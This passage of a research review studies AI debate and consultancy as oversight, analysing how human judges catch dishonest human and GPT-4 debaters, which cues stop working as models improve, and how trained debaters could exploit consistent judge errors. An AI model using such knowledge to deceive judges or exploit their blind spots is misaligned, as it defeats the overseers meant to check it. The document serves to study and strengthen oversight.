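One habit of the New York judges shows how hard it can be to tell these lessons apart. Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish lies heavily, yet judges usually ruled strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. This looks like good weighing of evidence, but many of the judges were competitive debaters who may have already followed this rule. The rule also depends on who is debating, because it works only if honest debaters rarely say false things. In two of the 24 failed debates, the honest debater had said something false and the other side had exposed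 it. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

The researchers concluded that judges had also based their decisions on superficial behavior in three of the failed debates and two of the 25 failed consultancies.

### Why suspicion cannot settle a debate

In a debate, one of the two sides must be right, so distrusting both equally gives the judge no reason to prefer either. Suppose that a judge rates how convincing each debater is, giving A 7 points out of 10 and B 5. If the judge becomes more suspicious and takes three points off everyone, A has 4 and B has 2, and A still wins. With x for each rating and s for the extra suspicion,

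(x_A − s) − (x_B − s) = x_A − x_B

General suspicion cancels out in debate when the judge lowers both debaters' ratings by the same amount. It doesn't cancel out in consultancy, because there is only one expert and the judge has to compare the rating with a threshold. A judge with a threshold of 4 would believe a consultant rated 5, but would reject the same consultant after taking off three points for suspicion. The rejection is correct only if the consultant is lying.

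Suspicion can still affect a debate by leading the judge to give all arguments less weight, which lowers the judge's confidence in the verdict. If the judge would have been 90% sure (odds of 9 to 1), halving the weight of the evidence, measured by the logarithm of the odds, reduces this to 75% (3 to 1). The winner is the same, but the judge loses less if the verdict is wrong. Suspicion may also lead the judge to ask for another round, and the new evidence may change the verdict.

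Debate accuracy is therefore a useful test. If it rises after feedback while the debaters and the number of rounds stay the same, general suspicion cannot explain the improvement. But suspicion alone could explain a rise in the number of dishonest consultants that judges catch.

### Honest and dishonest consultants compared

Psychologists separate the two with *signal detection theory*. In each session, the judge forms an impression of how honest the consultant is. The theory treats these impressions as numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for honest consultants and one for dishonest ones. The judge believes the consultant whenever the impression is above a cut-off.

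Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between them. If H is the share of honest consultants the judge believes and F is the share of dishonest ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The judge leans towards trust if c is negative and towards distrust if c is positive.

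Michael and colleagues report that dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. Their overall accuracy in human consultancy was 74%. If half of the consultants were honest, judges must have been right in about 88% of the honest sessions, because the average of 60% and 88% is 74%. This gives

d′ = z(0.88) − z(0.40) = 1.18 + 0.25 = 1.43

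c = −½ × (1.18 − 0.25) ≈ −0.46

The experimenters assigned sides at random, so the split may not have been exactly even. If 45% to 55% of the consultants were dishonest, accuracy with honest ones was between 85% and 91%, which makes little difference to the conclusions.

For GPT-4, the study gives both figures. Judges were right in 74% of sessions when it was honest and 87% when it was dishonest.

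| | Human consultants | GPT-4 consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right when the consultant was honest | 88% (derived) | 74% |
| Judge right when the consultant was dishonest | 60% | 87% |
| Judge sided with the consultant | 64% | 43% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.5 (trust) | +0.2 (distrust) |
| Actual accuracy | 74% | 80% |
| Accuracy with the same d′ and no bias | 76% | 81% |

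The last row comes from the formula Φ(d′/2), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. Judges trusted human consultants too much and GPT-4 too little, but removing these biases would have added only one or two percentage points to their accuracy. To do much better, they would have needed to distinguish honest consultants from dishonest ones more reliably.

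Bias has a much larger effect on which mistakes judges make. If judges had been as biased towards distrusting human consultants as they actually were towards trusting them, they would have been right in 60% of honest sessions and 88% of dishonest ones, and their overall accuracy would still have been 74%. A study that counted only the lies judges caught would have reported this as a 28-point improvement.

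The difference in discrimination between human and GPT-4 consultants is about 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.45, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in bias is harder to attribute to chance. If judges had been equally ready to side with both kinds of consultant, and the sessions were independent, a gap as large as the one between 64% and 43% would appear less than 1% of the time.

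### Why judges distrusted GPT-4

Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied clumsily, so judges who caught it in a lie knew it was arguing the dishonest side. When it was honest, judges found no lie but could not be sure they hadn't missed one.

A judge who knew GPT-4 well would have treated the absence of a clumsy lie as evidence of honesty. If GPT-4 was equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and told a clumsy lie in 80% of its dishonest sessions and none of its honest ones, the probability that it was honest in a session without a clumsy lie would be 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. Judges can learn this from feedback, but only if they keep track of the sessions in which nothing suspicious happened as well as those in which they caught a lie.

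The distrust may also come from judges holding an AI model to a human standard. Human consultants quoted an average of 402 new characters per round, out of a possible 500, while GPT-4 consultants quoted only 169. A judge used to human consultants could have taken GPT-4's limited evidence as a sign of lying even when it was defending the right answer.

A third explanation is that judges had become more suspicious in general by the time they questioned GPT-4. The researchers introduced it last, so judges had usually received more feedback by then. The averages therefore cannot show whether the type of debater or the judge's experience caused the change in bias. The released data might help separate the two. If general suspicion was growing over the summer, judges should also have sided with human consultants less often in August than in June.

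### What the same arithmetic predicts for debate

Signal detection theory also predicts how accurate judges would be if they treated a debate as two separate consultancies and chose the expert who seemed more honest. The difference between the two impressions would have an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so accuracy would be Φ(d′/√2). For human debaters, this gives

Φ(1.43 ÷ 1.41) ≈ 84%

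Judges were right in 84% of human debates, exactly as predicted. The exact match is partly luck, because the uncertainty in d′ allows any prediction from about 73% to 92%. Debates were also shorter than consultancies, and the debaters could answer each other. Still, the calculation shows that debate could beat consultancy by ten points just by letting judges compare two experts, even if neither refuted anything and the judges learned nothing new.

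For GPT-4, the formula predicts about 89%, but judges reached only 78%. One possible reason is that they caught GPT-4 consultants by asking about the other answer, and had less reason to ask when a second debater was already defending it. If so, this skill did not carry over from consultancy to debate, even with the same model.

### Advice from the group sessions

The tactics that participants recorded in their group sessions are the most direct evidence of what they thought they had learned. Much of their advice on consultancy makes up for the lack of an opposing debater. They advised judges to push for a lot of evidence and to name the quotations they want the consultant to extend. They also advised judges to tell the consultant the best story they can think of for the other answer, because even an honest consultant will then look harder for evidence against it.

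If a judge asks for evidence in favor of the other answer, a dishonest consultant can easily reply that there is none. Participants recommended asking for evidence *against* the other answer, which is harder to refuse. They also suggested asking for one passage from the beginning of the story and one from the end.

Another tip was to pick passages at random from parts of the story that the consultant had not mentioned. This is more useful for making a dishonest consultant explain a passage he or she did not choose, which may lead to a contradiction, than for finding a decisive line. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so a 500-character quotation covers about 2% of one, and four random requests would find a particular line only about 7% of the time.

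The advice on GPT-4 is mostly about its weaknesses. Participants told one another to look for arguments with few quotations, or with quotations unrelated to the point, because GPT-4 was bad at putting a misleading spin on the text. They found that asking it to summarize the whole story might reveal the correct answer. They also recommended giving it orders as one would with ChatGPT, for example by telling it that it would lose the judge's vote unless it replied only with quotations.

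| Advice to judges | Mainly about | Against a better dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the text around a quotation | Protocol | Still useful, but less so with longer sources |
| Ask for evidence against the other answer | Weighing evidence | Partly useful, since a skilled liar can find misleading evidence |
| Present the case for the other answer | Weighing evidence | Partly useful, for the same reason |
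| Do not trust someone just for engaging with you | Weighing evidence | Still useful |
| Stop with low confidence if you are learning little | Protocol and scoring | Still useful |
| Demand bulleted lists or replies made up of quotations | GPT-4 | May bring more evidence, but the debater still selects it |
| Treat few or irrelevant quotations as a sign of lying | GPT-4 | Useless once the debater quotes well |
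| Ask for a summary of the story | GPT-4 | Useless once the debater slants the summary |
| Ask about the other answer and wait for a slip | GPT-4 | Useless once the debater stays in its role |

The clearest example of a debater-specific cue is a question that worked on GPT-4 but not reliably on people. When judges asked GPT-4 about the other answer, its replies often revealed that it was being dishonest. Asking a human consultant for evidence supporting the other answer could fail, and consultants learned how to handle the request during the same sessions. A dishonest consultant could deny that any existed, or pretend to cooperate if the judge was getting suspicious.

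GPT-4's slips may also have come from being trained to be helpful and honest, which Michael and colleagues note may partly explain its weakness as a dishonest consultant. A developer who trained a model to win debates could remove these slips without making the model more truthful.

A cue that no longer works can be worse than no cue at all. Suppose that a model uses few quotations in 60% of its dishonest sessions and 20% of its honest ones, and that the two kinds of session are equally common. A judge who called a session dishonest whenever it had few quotations would be right in 60% of dishonest sessions and 80% of honest ones, or 70% overall. If the next model uses few quotations in 20% of its dishonest sessions and 40% of its honest ones, the same judge would be right in only 20% of dishonest sessions and 60% of honest ones, or 40% overall, which is worse than guessing.

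### Training people to detect lies

Psychologists who train people to detect lies have also had trouble separating skill from suspicion. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 206 studies, Bond and DePaulo found that people with no special aids were right about 54% of the time. They correctly identified 61% of true statements and 48% of lies, which corresponds to a d′ of only 0.2 and a slight bias towards judging statements true.

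Lying produces few reliable signs. In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues reviewed research on 158 possible cues and found that most had no connection with deception and the rest were generally weak.

The judges in New York, whose d′ with human consultants was 1.4, had large advantages over the people in these lie-detection experiments. They could ask questions and demand verified quotations, and a session ran to about 1,000 words, while the statements in lie-detection experiments are typically under 120 words. The lie-detection results are therefore a better guide to what training changes than to how accurate debate judges can become.

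Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, applied signal detection theory to police work. They compared 44 North American investigators with 20 untrained students and 20 students trained in interrogation techniques. Everyone watched eight suspects, four of whom were guilty, deny a crime. Training and experience did not help people tell true denials from false ones, but made them more likely to judge that a suspect was lying. The investigators were also more confident than the students. Meissner and Kassin call this tendency to judge suspects as lying "investigator bias" and also found it in earlier studies.

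Training can reduce accuracy. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an earlier experiment in which some observers learned the Reid technique, a method of police interviewing that includes looking for signs of deception. The trained observers were less accurate and more confident than the untrained ones.

The wider evidence is more encouraging. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) combined 30 studies in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* and found that training raised overall accuracy by about 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, accuracy rose by 0.42 standard deviations for lies and by a statistically insignificant 0.06 for truths.

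Greater suspicion alone does not seem to explain these results, because it would have led people to reject more true statements as well as catch more lies. On average, they did not reject more true statements, so some of the training must have improved their ability to tell the two apart. But accuracy with true statements varied widely, falling significantly in three studies and rising significantly in six, so the average may combine useful programs with others that mainly changed people's bias. When training taught people to look for signs of truth, only their accuracy with true statements improved. Hauch and colleagues warn that this, too, could be a change in bias.

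Masip and colleagues (2009) taught people worthless cues for telling lies from truths. Those who learned supposed signs of lying judged more statements to be lies, and those who learned supposed signs of truth judged more to be true. A debate judge who draws the wrong lesson from seeing a few correct answers could likewise become more suspicious or more trusting.

Feedback alone helped little. In four studies that told people only whether their judgments were correct, the average gain was 0.19 standard deviations. Excluding one unusually positive study reduced it to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Hauch and colleagues suggest that people learned whether they were right but not which cues they should have used. In three studies that combined feedback with teaching specific cues, gains were about 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations, though that is too few studies for a reliable estimate.

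Training in what people say produced a gain of about 0.65 standard deviations, more than training in how they look or sound. That is promising for written debates, where judges have only the words. But the verbal signs taught in these programs, such as how much detail someone gives, come mainly from research on people describing their own experiences. In a hidden-passage task, both debaters can read the passage, so even a dishonest one can give plenty of detail.

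People can also master a cue without becoming better at detecting lies. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to training in recognizing very brief facial expressions, bogus training or no training. Those who got the real training were no better at judging whether people on video were telling the truth.

### When the expert is usually right

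Feedback can also teach judges to trust too much, depending on how often the expert is honest. In the standard consultancy protocol, judges soon learn from feedback that blind trust is a poor strategy. With an AI assistant that is right 75% of the time, feedback would usually reward blind trust.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an AI assistant's answers. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was usually correct, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

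GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants' final accuracy was 73% with the research suggestions and 74% without them, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer. After their research, they were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

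Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed conversations from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI model had answered questions more accurately than either could alone. On factual questions, people were most accurate when they did not discuss the question with the model. The reanalysis suggests that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The pattern does not prove this, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

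The strategy can look like successful oversight. If a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 75% of which are correct, their combined accuracy is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75, or 85%. They reach this accuracy without the person catching any of the model's mistakes on the questions the person couldn't answer alone.

Judges trained in consultancy may be too suspicious of an assistant that is usually honest. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, and judges are as accurate with honest and dishonest experts as they were in the New York study. With the distrust they showed towards GPT-4, their overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 74% + 0.1 × 87%, or about 75%. With the trust they showed towards human consultants, it would be about 85%. Judges who always trusted the assistant would score 90% but miss every error. Supervisors who most want to avoid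 missing a dangerous lie might reasonably prefer the more suspicious judges despite their lower overall accuracy, so researchers should report accuracy with honest and dishonest experts separately.

### A test of what carries over

A transfer test could show which of the five lessons judges have learned. It would add a second debater and new kinds of questions to the randomized comparison of judges with and without feedback. After a first set of debates and consultancies, the researchers would randomly assign judges to receive feedback on debater A, receive feedback on debater B, or practice without feedback.

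No judge would get feedback in the final test. The test would include both debaters, new stories with questions by the same writers, and questions by other writers about another subject. Judges could ask questions in some sessions and would only read a finished transcript in others.

The test needs consultancies as well as debates, because general suspicion shows up only when there is no second expert to compare. For judges who got feedback on A, each explanation predicts a different pattern of gains over the comparison group:

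| What judges learned | A, same kind of question | B, same kind of question | B, new kind of question | Additional sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General suspicion | No gain in debate | No gain in debate | No gain in debate | In consultancy, judges catch more lies but reject more honest experts |
| Cues specific to A | Gain | No gain, or a loss | No gain, or a loss | The gain may return when A argues about the new subject |
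| Handling the protocol | Gain | Gain | Gain | The gain shrinks when judges only read transcripts |
| Question writers' conventions | Gain | Gain | No gain | Opening probabilities improve before anyone argues |
| Better weighing of evidence | Gain | Gain | Gain | The gain remains when judges only read transcripts |

Judges would probably learn several of these at once, so the size of each gain matters. Suppose the comparison group is right in 78% of debates with either debater, and the other groups get these results:

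| Feedback during training | Test on A | Test on B |
|---|---|---|
| On debater A | 86% | 80% |
| On debater B | 79% | 85% |

Judges gain an average of 7.5 points (eight or seven) with the debater they trained on, but only 1.5 (one or two) with the other debater. About six of the 7.5 points therefore come from learning one debater's habits. Training some judges on debater A and others on debater B matters because B might be harder to judge. If everyone had trained on A, lower accuracy with B could have looked like a failure to transfer.

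To detect a pattern this strong with 80% power, the researchers would need about 310 debates for each of the four figures in the table, or about 1,250 in total, plus more for the comparison group. That is about a third more judgments than Khan and colleagues collected in their final test. Detecting a weaker pattern, or making separate estimates for each kind of question, would take many more debates.

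If debater B is another version of the same model as debater A, the two may share habits, such as dropping quotations when they are losing, and judges who had learned only those habits would seem to have learned something general. The researchers would do better to use a model from another developer, or a person, and to repeat the test with several debaters.

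## Whether trained human judges can keep up with stronger AI debaters

Judges who have learned one AI debater's habits may have to start again when its developer retrains or replaces it. Developers can change a model faster than people can learn, so human judges would fall behind if every improvement in debating made judging harder. However, some evidence from 2024 suggests that judges become more accurate when both debaters improve.

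### How long human judging takes

Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments in over a thousand hours of judges' time. If the total was close to a thousand hours, each judgment took about nine minutes:

1,000 × 60 ÷ 6,476 ≈ 9.3 minutes

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 debates and wants a human verdict on each. At this pace, the judging would take about 15,000 hours. A team of 21 judges, as in that study, would need more than four months of full-time work, which would cost about $540,000 at $35 an hour. A large AI company could afford this, but the delay would be a bigger problem because the model cannot learn from a verdict until a judge has given it.

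Even a small training run needs many verdicts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the researchers trained a model with only eight billion parameters on 1,252 questions. They ran two rounds of debate per question, and each round produced four transcripts to judge because one debater wrote alternative speeches. They did all of this twice, so the training used about 20,000 verdicts, which came from an AI judge. At nine minutes per verdict, human judges would have needed about 3,100 hours.

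Developers can collect human verdicts in advance, but the verdicts will describe an older model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes this point about human labels in general. Labels are expensive, and companies usually collect them in batches, so a model may no longer produce the kind of output that people judged by the time it trains on them.

Learning to judge a new debater takes much less time than judging all of its debates. A judge needs about 100 high-confidence verdicts to tell a 5% error rate from a 12% one. If half of the judge's verdicts are highly confident, the judge needs about 200 debates, which take about 31 hours. A developer who released a new debater every few months could give judges that much practice each time. But a model changes continuously during training, and judges could not retrain after every change.

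### The supply of questions with known answers

Correctness feedback requires questions with known answers, and good ones are scarce. Khan and colleagues could use each story only once with human judges. After they removed easy, ambiguous and badly written questions, 200 were left. A judge who practiced on 200 debates to get used to one new debater would use them all.

Researchers can write more questions about stories, but debate would be most useful for questions that have no answer key, such as whether a proposed scientific experiment is well designed. Judges of those debates would have to rely on what they had learned elsewhere.

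In a progress update from autumn 2023, Anthropic proposed a way to test this with AI judges. The researchers would train debaters and a judge together on tasks with known answers, then stop training the judge and move to a new task, where the debaters would keep training by trying to win. The researchers would also know the answers to the new task, but would use them only to check whether the judge's accuracy rose as the debaters improved.

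Researchers could run a similar test with people by stopping the feedback, changing the subject and letting the debaters continue to improve. This would show whether judges can still decide correctly without feedback, which they will not have in practice. The transfer test described earlier would not answer this question because it compares fixed debaters.

### Why stronger debaters may be easier to judge

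Debating skill helps both sides, so it matters whether the honest side gains more. Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, which chess organizations use to rank players. They gave each AI debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. When two copies of the same model debate, the ratings predict a judge accuracy of

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−g/400))

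where g is the model's rating for correct answers minus its rating for incorrect ones.

| Advantage of the correct side (g) | Predicted judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 350 | 88% |

If the ratings for correct and incorrect answers both rise by 300 points, judges' accuracy stays the same. If the rating for correct answers rises by 300 points and the rating for incorrect answers by 200, the gap g between them grows by 100, and judges become more accurate without learning anything.

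Khan and colleagues found this second pattern with AI judges. They made 20 debaters from four models released in 2023, strengthening some by having them write several drafts and another model pick the most persuasive. The more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when defending correct answers. When copies of the same model debated each other on a separate set of questions, AI judges were more accurate when the models were more persuasive. In consultancy, accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive.

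In January 2024, the same team tested weaker debaters with human judges, who gave 519 verdicts on 32 questions with either Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 as the expert. AI judges had rated the GPT-4-Turbo debater from the main test 62 points above Claude 2.1 and 201 points above GPT-3.5, so it would be expected to beat them in about 59% and 76% of debates. The human judges were less accurate with both weaker models than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models.

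This result supports the view that judges do not need to keep up. The judges had more practice by then than in any earlier experiment, so inexperience cannot explain the lower accuracy, though tiredness or harder questions could. Accuracy was also similar with both weaker models, although AI judges rated one far stronger. People and AI judges seem to find different arguments persuasive, so a higher rating from AI judges does not guarantee that people will find a debater easier to judge.

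Khan and colleagues also read every transcript from their main test that had led to a wrong verdict. In 67% of these debates, the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 26%, the honest debater had not answered the other side properly, and in 25%, the judge had misread something or overlooked important evidence. Some debates had several of these problems, but the honest debater's mistakes were more common than the judge's. Better debaters could prevent many of these failures without further training for judges.

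There is no similar reason for hope with consultancy, because in 74% of the failed consultancies the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, and a more skilled consultant would hide it better.

### Better evidence or better rebuttals

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested whether the advantage remains after training. The debaters trained to win the approval of an AI judge that stayed the same throughout. By the end, the model beat its original version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy had risen by four percentage points. Training consultants in the same way did not make the judge more accurate.

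The usual explanation is that a stronger opponent exposes more errors. The experiment gives little support for this, because the researchers also tested versions in which nobody could respond to anyone:

| What the AI judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

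The judge was nine points more accurate with a debate than with one consultant, and seven of those points came from seeing the case for both answers. The judge was also equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, even though one-turn debates leave no room for rebuttal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference to its AI judges.

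The debaters seem to have helped the judge mainly by presenting more evidence. After training, they quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The trained consultants quoted less, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

In a hidden-passage task, a debater who provides more verified quotations gives the judge more facts. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct. The encouraging results may therefore not apply where evidence is harder to check, because a more persuasive debater might produce more convincing inventions instead of better quotations.

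The debaters in the self-play experiment were also much less capable than their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo. Their only advantage was that they could read the story. The experiment shows that a judge can benefit when better-informed debaters improve, but it does not show what happens when the debaters reason better than the judge.

Not every experiment found that stronger debaters helped. Anthropic trained debaters based on Claude 2, a model from 2023, and found no strong link between their skill and the accuracy of its AI judges. The researchers thought the limits of models at the time were a more likely cause than a flaw in debate.

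### Why stronger debaters may be harder to judge

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent AI models with skilled human persuaders. People in Britain rated how much they agreed with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics as a group and spent about eight hours on paid research. They shifted opinions by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

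The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 took part in two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. This is much richer feedback than a debate judge gets from learning the correct answer. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

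The coaching taught people to persuade, so it is only indirect evidence about judges. But it shows that experts can study a stronger AI closely, change how they argue, and still make little progress against it.

The AI's lead depended on how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. Debate experiments already limit length. Khan and colleagues allowed 150 words per argument, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* allowed 100 words per turn. These limits are two or three times the length of the restricted AI's messages, but they would remove part of the advantage.

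The persuasion study is also a poor guide to judges' accuracy in debate, because it measured changes of opinion on policies, which have no official correct answer, and nobody argued for the other side. In that second respect it is closer to consultancy. In debate, a dishonest debater who is more persuasive than any person would face an equally persuasive opponent. Still, the AI's advantage over people was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, which is worrying because judges by design know less than the debaters.

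Other research from 2026 suggests that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting consistent errors in judgment, and that debaters trained against a weaker AI judge can learn to do so. The first claim is theoretical and the second comes from an experiment with an AI judge, so neither was tested on human judges.

A made-up example shows why consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose that one type of misleading argument fools judges half the time, and everything else a dishonest debater tries fools them 10% of the time. If dishonest debaters use the misleading argument in 5% of debates, judges are right in

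0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%

Training rewards whatever wins, so the debaters use this argument more and more. Once they use it in 60% of debates, accuracy falls to

0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 50% = 66%

The judges now face the argument they judge worst more often, though they are no worse at judging any particular argument. Feedback given before the change would hardly have helped, since 24 practice debates would have included that argument about once. After the change, 24 debates would include it about 14 times, and judges would make about seven mistakes on it, which gives them a much better chance of noticing the pattern.

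An honest opponent might point out the trick, but the judge has to check what the opponent says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this with AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and another, the critic, said whether it agreed. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. As a result, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less with a critic present.

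With only five pairings, this is more a hypothesis than a rule. If it also holds for people, stronger debaters would meet the first condition more easily, because they would know more than the judge. The second condition depends on the judge, and training could help. Judges who stop checking because a capable debater sounds confident could lose the benefit of that debater's knowledge.

### Feedback that continues as debaters improve

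In the example above, the continuous feedback that Michael and colleagues suggest would let judges discover the misleading argument after it became common. It could also show them when a cue specific to one debater had stopped working.

It would not take much judging to notice that something had gone wrong. Suppose judges are usually right 88% of the time, and a new version of the debater lowers this to 80%. Researchers could detect the drop with 80% power from about 150 debates:

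n = [(1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) ÷ 0.08]² ≈ 150

That would take about 23 hours of judging, shared among several people. A developer could repeat this check many times during a large training run. But each check would use up three quarters of the 200 questions that Khan and colleagues had for human judges, unless the developer brought in new judges who had not seen them.

No published experiment has given human judges continuing feedback while AI debaters trained against them. Anthropic's update describes a version with an AI judge, in which the debaters trained to win and the judge trained on the correct answers to the same questions. At three stages of the judge's training, the researchers tested it on 500 new questions, with debaters of varying skill. They also trained a "blind" judge that saw only the question and the two answers.

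| Training steps | Judge who read the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge did not improve, so the other judge had probably not just learned which kinds of answer tend to be correct. Better debaters cannot explain the gain either, because each version of the judge faced the same range of debaters. Correctness feedback seems to have made the judge better at using arguments. The judge also coped better when the dishonest debater was stronger than the honest one, though this mismatch still reduced its accuracy considerably.

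This result is encouraging for feedback in general, but it does not show how quickly people would learn. The judge also trained with the debaters it later faced, so some of the gain may have come from learning their habits. Its new questions were of the same kind as the old ones, so it is unclear whether it could have judged debates about another subject.

Continuing feedback has the same weakness when people are the judges. A dishonest debater might use one kind of argument about stories and another about scientific experiments. Judges would then get better at detecting the first but miss the second, and the regular checks would show nothing wrong.

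### Combining several judges' verdicts

Developers could also make up for individual mistakes by asking several people to judge each question. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98% this way, and the method doesn't require judges to learn anything.

If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

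p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.88, this gives 96%. With five judges it would be almost 99%. Khan and colleagues' results are close to these figures, so their judges' mistakes must have been largely independent. One reason is that the software generated a separate debate on each question for each judge. Judges who saw a good quotation from the honest debater could therefore outvote one who had seen a worse one. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether pooling corrected mainly the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. Pooling would probably have helped less if all the judges had read the same transcript.

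Pooling judges' votes lowers accuracy when most judges share the same error. If each judge has only a 40% chance of resisting a misleading argument, a majority of five resists it only 32% of the time. Debaters who train to exploit consistent errors would produce more and more debates where this happens.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported smaller gains. The researchers combined verdicts that people had already given into group decisions, giving confident verdicts more weight. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards (p = 0.028), which is consistent with 33 of 72 groups being correct before and 47 after. Most of that rise came from reading the debates. Individual judges were right about 61% of the time afterwards, so combining their verdicts added only about four points.

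For three judges who are each right 61% of the time, the formula predicts that pooling their judgments gives 66% accuracy, a gain of five points. Pooling adds little when individual judges are only slightly better than chance, which is also when supervisors would most need help.

In that study, letting people discuss a debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it. Voting did not significantly help AI judges, and increasing their number from three to seven made no clear difference. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge AI panels from 58% to 64% when the judges came from different models. This suggests that varying the judges protects against shared errors better than adding more of them, but the researchers did not test whether the same is true of people.

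Pooling also makes the shortage of judging time worse. Six verdicts on each of 100,000 debates would take about 93,000 hours. Developers could save time by getting one verdict per debate and asking for more only when the judge is unsure. Confident mistakes would then go uncorrected, so developers would also need to recheck a random sample of confident verdicts.

### AI judges trained on human verdicts

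An AI judge trained on human verdicts could decide far more debates than people can. Developers could instead train the judge on correct answers, and the choice affects its accuracy and where they can use it.

Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the New York University study. Training it to give only the correct answer made it more accurate, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it less accurate. The researchers think that such models have difficulty weighing arguments, and that copying a person's reasoning kept this one from learning to weigh them itself. GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, so a current model might give different results.

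*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes a GPT-4-Turbo judge trained on human verdicts and confidence, without the reasoning behind them. The training data came from 851 debates and 760 consultancies from the New York University study and from Khan and colleagues. The researchers estimate that about 10% of the human verdicts were wrong. The trained judge was still more accurate and better calibrated than the original model on transcripts it had not seen.

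| AI judge | What it learned to reproduce | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Correct answers | Rose |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Human reasoning | Fell |
| GPT-4-Turbo (the self-play study) | Human verdicts and confidence | Rose |
| Judge based on Claude 2 (Anthropic) | Correct answers, while debaters trained | Rose from 73.1% to 77.7% |

The studies used different models and data, so the comparison does not show that correct answers are better than human verdicts. Correct answers contain no human errors, but developers have them only for questions already settled. People can give verdicts on any question, so human verdicts are more useful for extending supervision to new subjects, as long as people judge those subjects well.

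They would also save a lot of time. At nine minutes each, 1,611 verdicts take about 250 hours, less than a tenth of the time people would have needed to judge the 20,000 transcripts from the self-play training.

The harm done by the 10% of verdicts that were wrong depends on the kind of mistakes people made. If the mistakes were random, there is no pattern to learn, and the AI judge may end up more accurate than the people whose verdicts it was trained on. If people consistently fell for one kind of argument, the AI judge will learn to accept it too. It would then make the same error throughout a training run, giving the debaters thousands of chances to find it.

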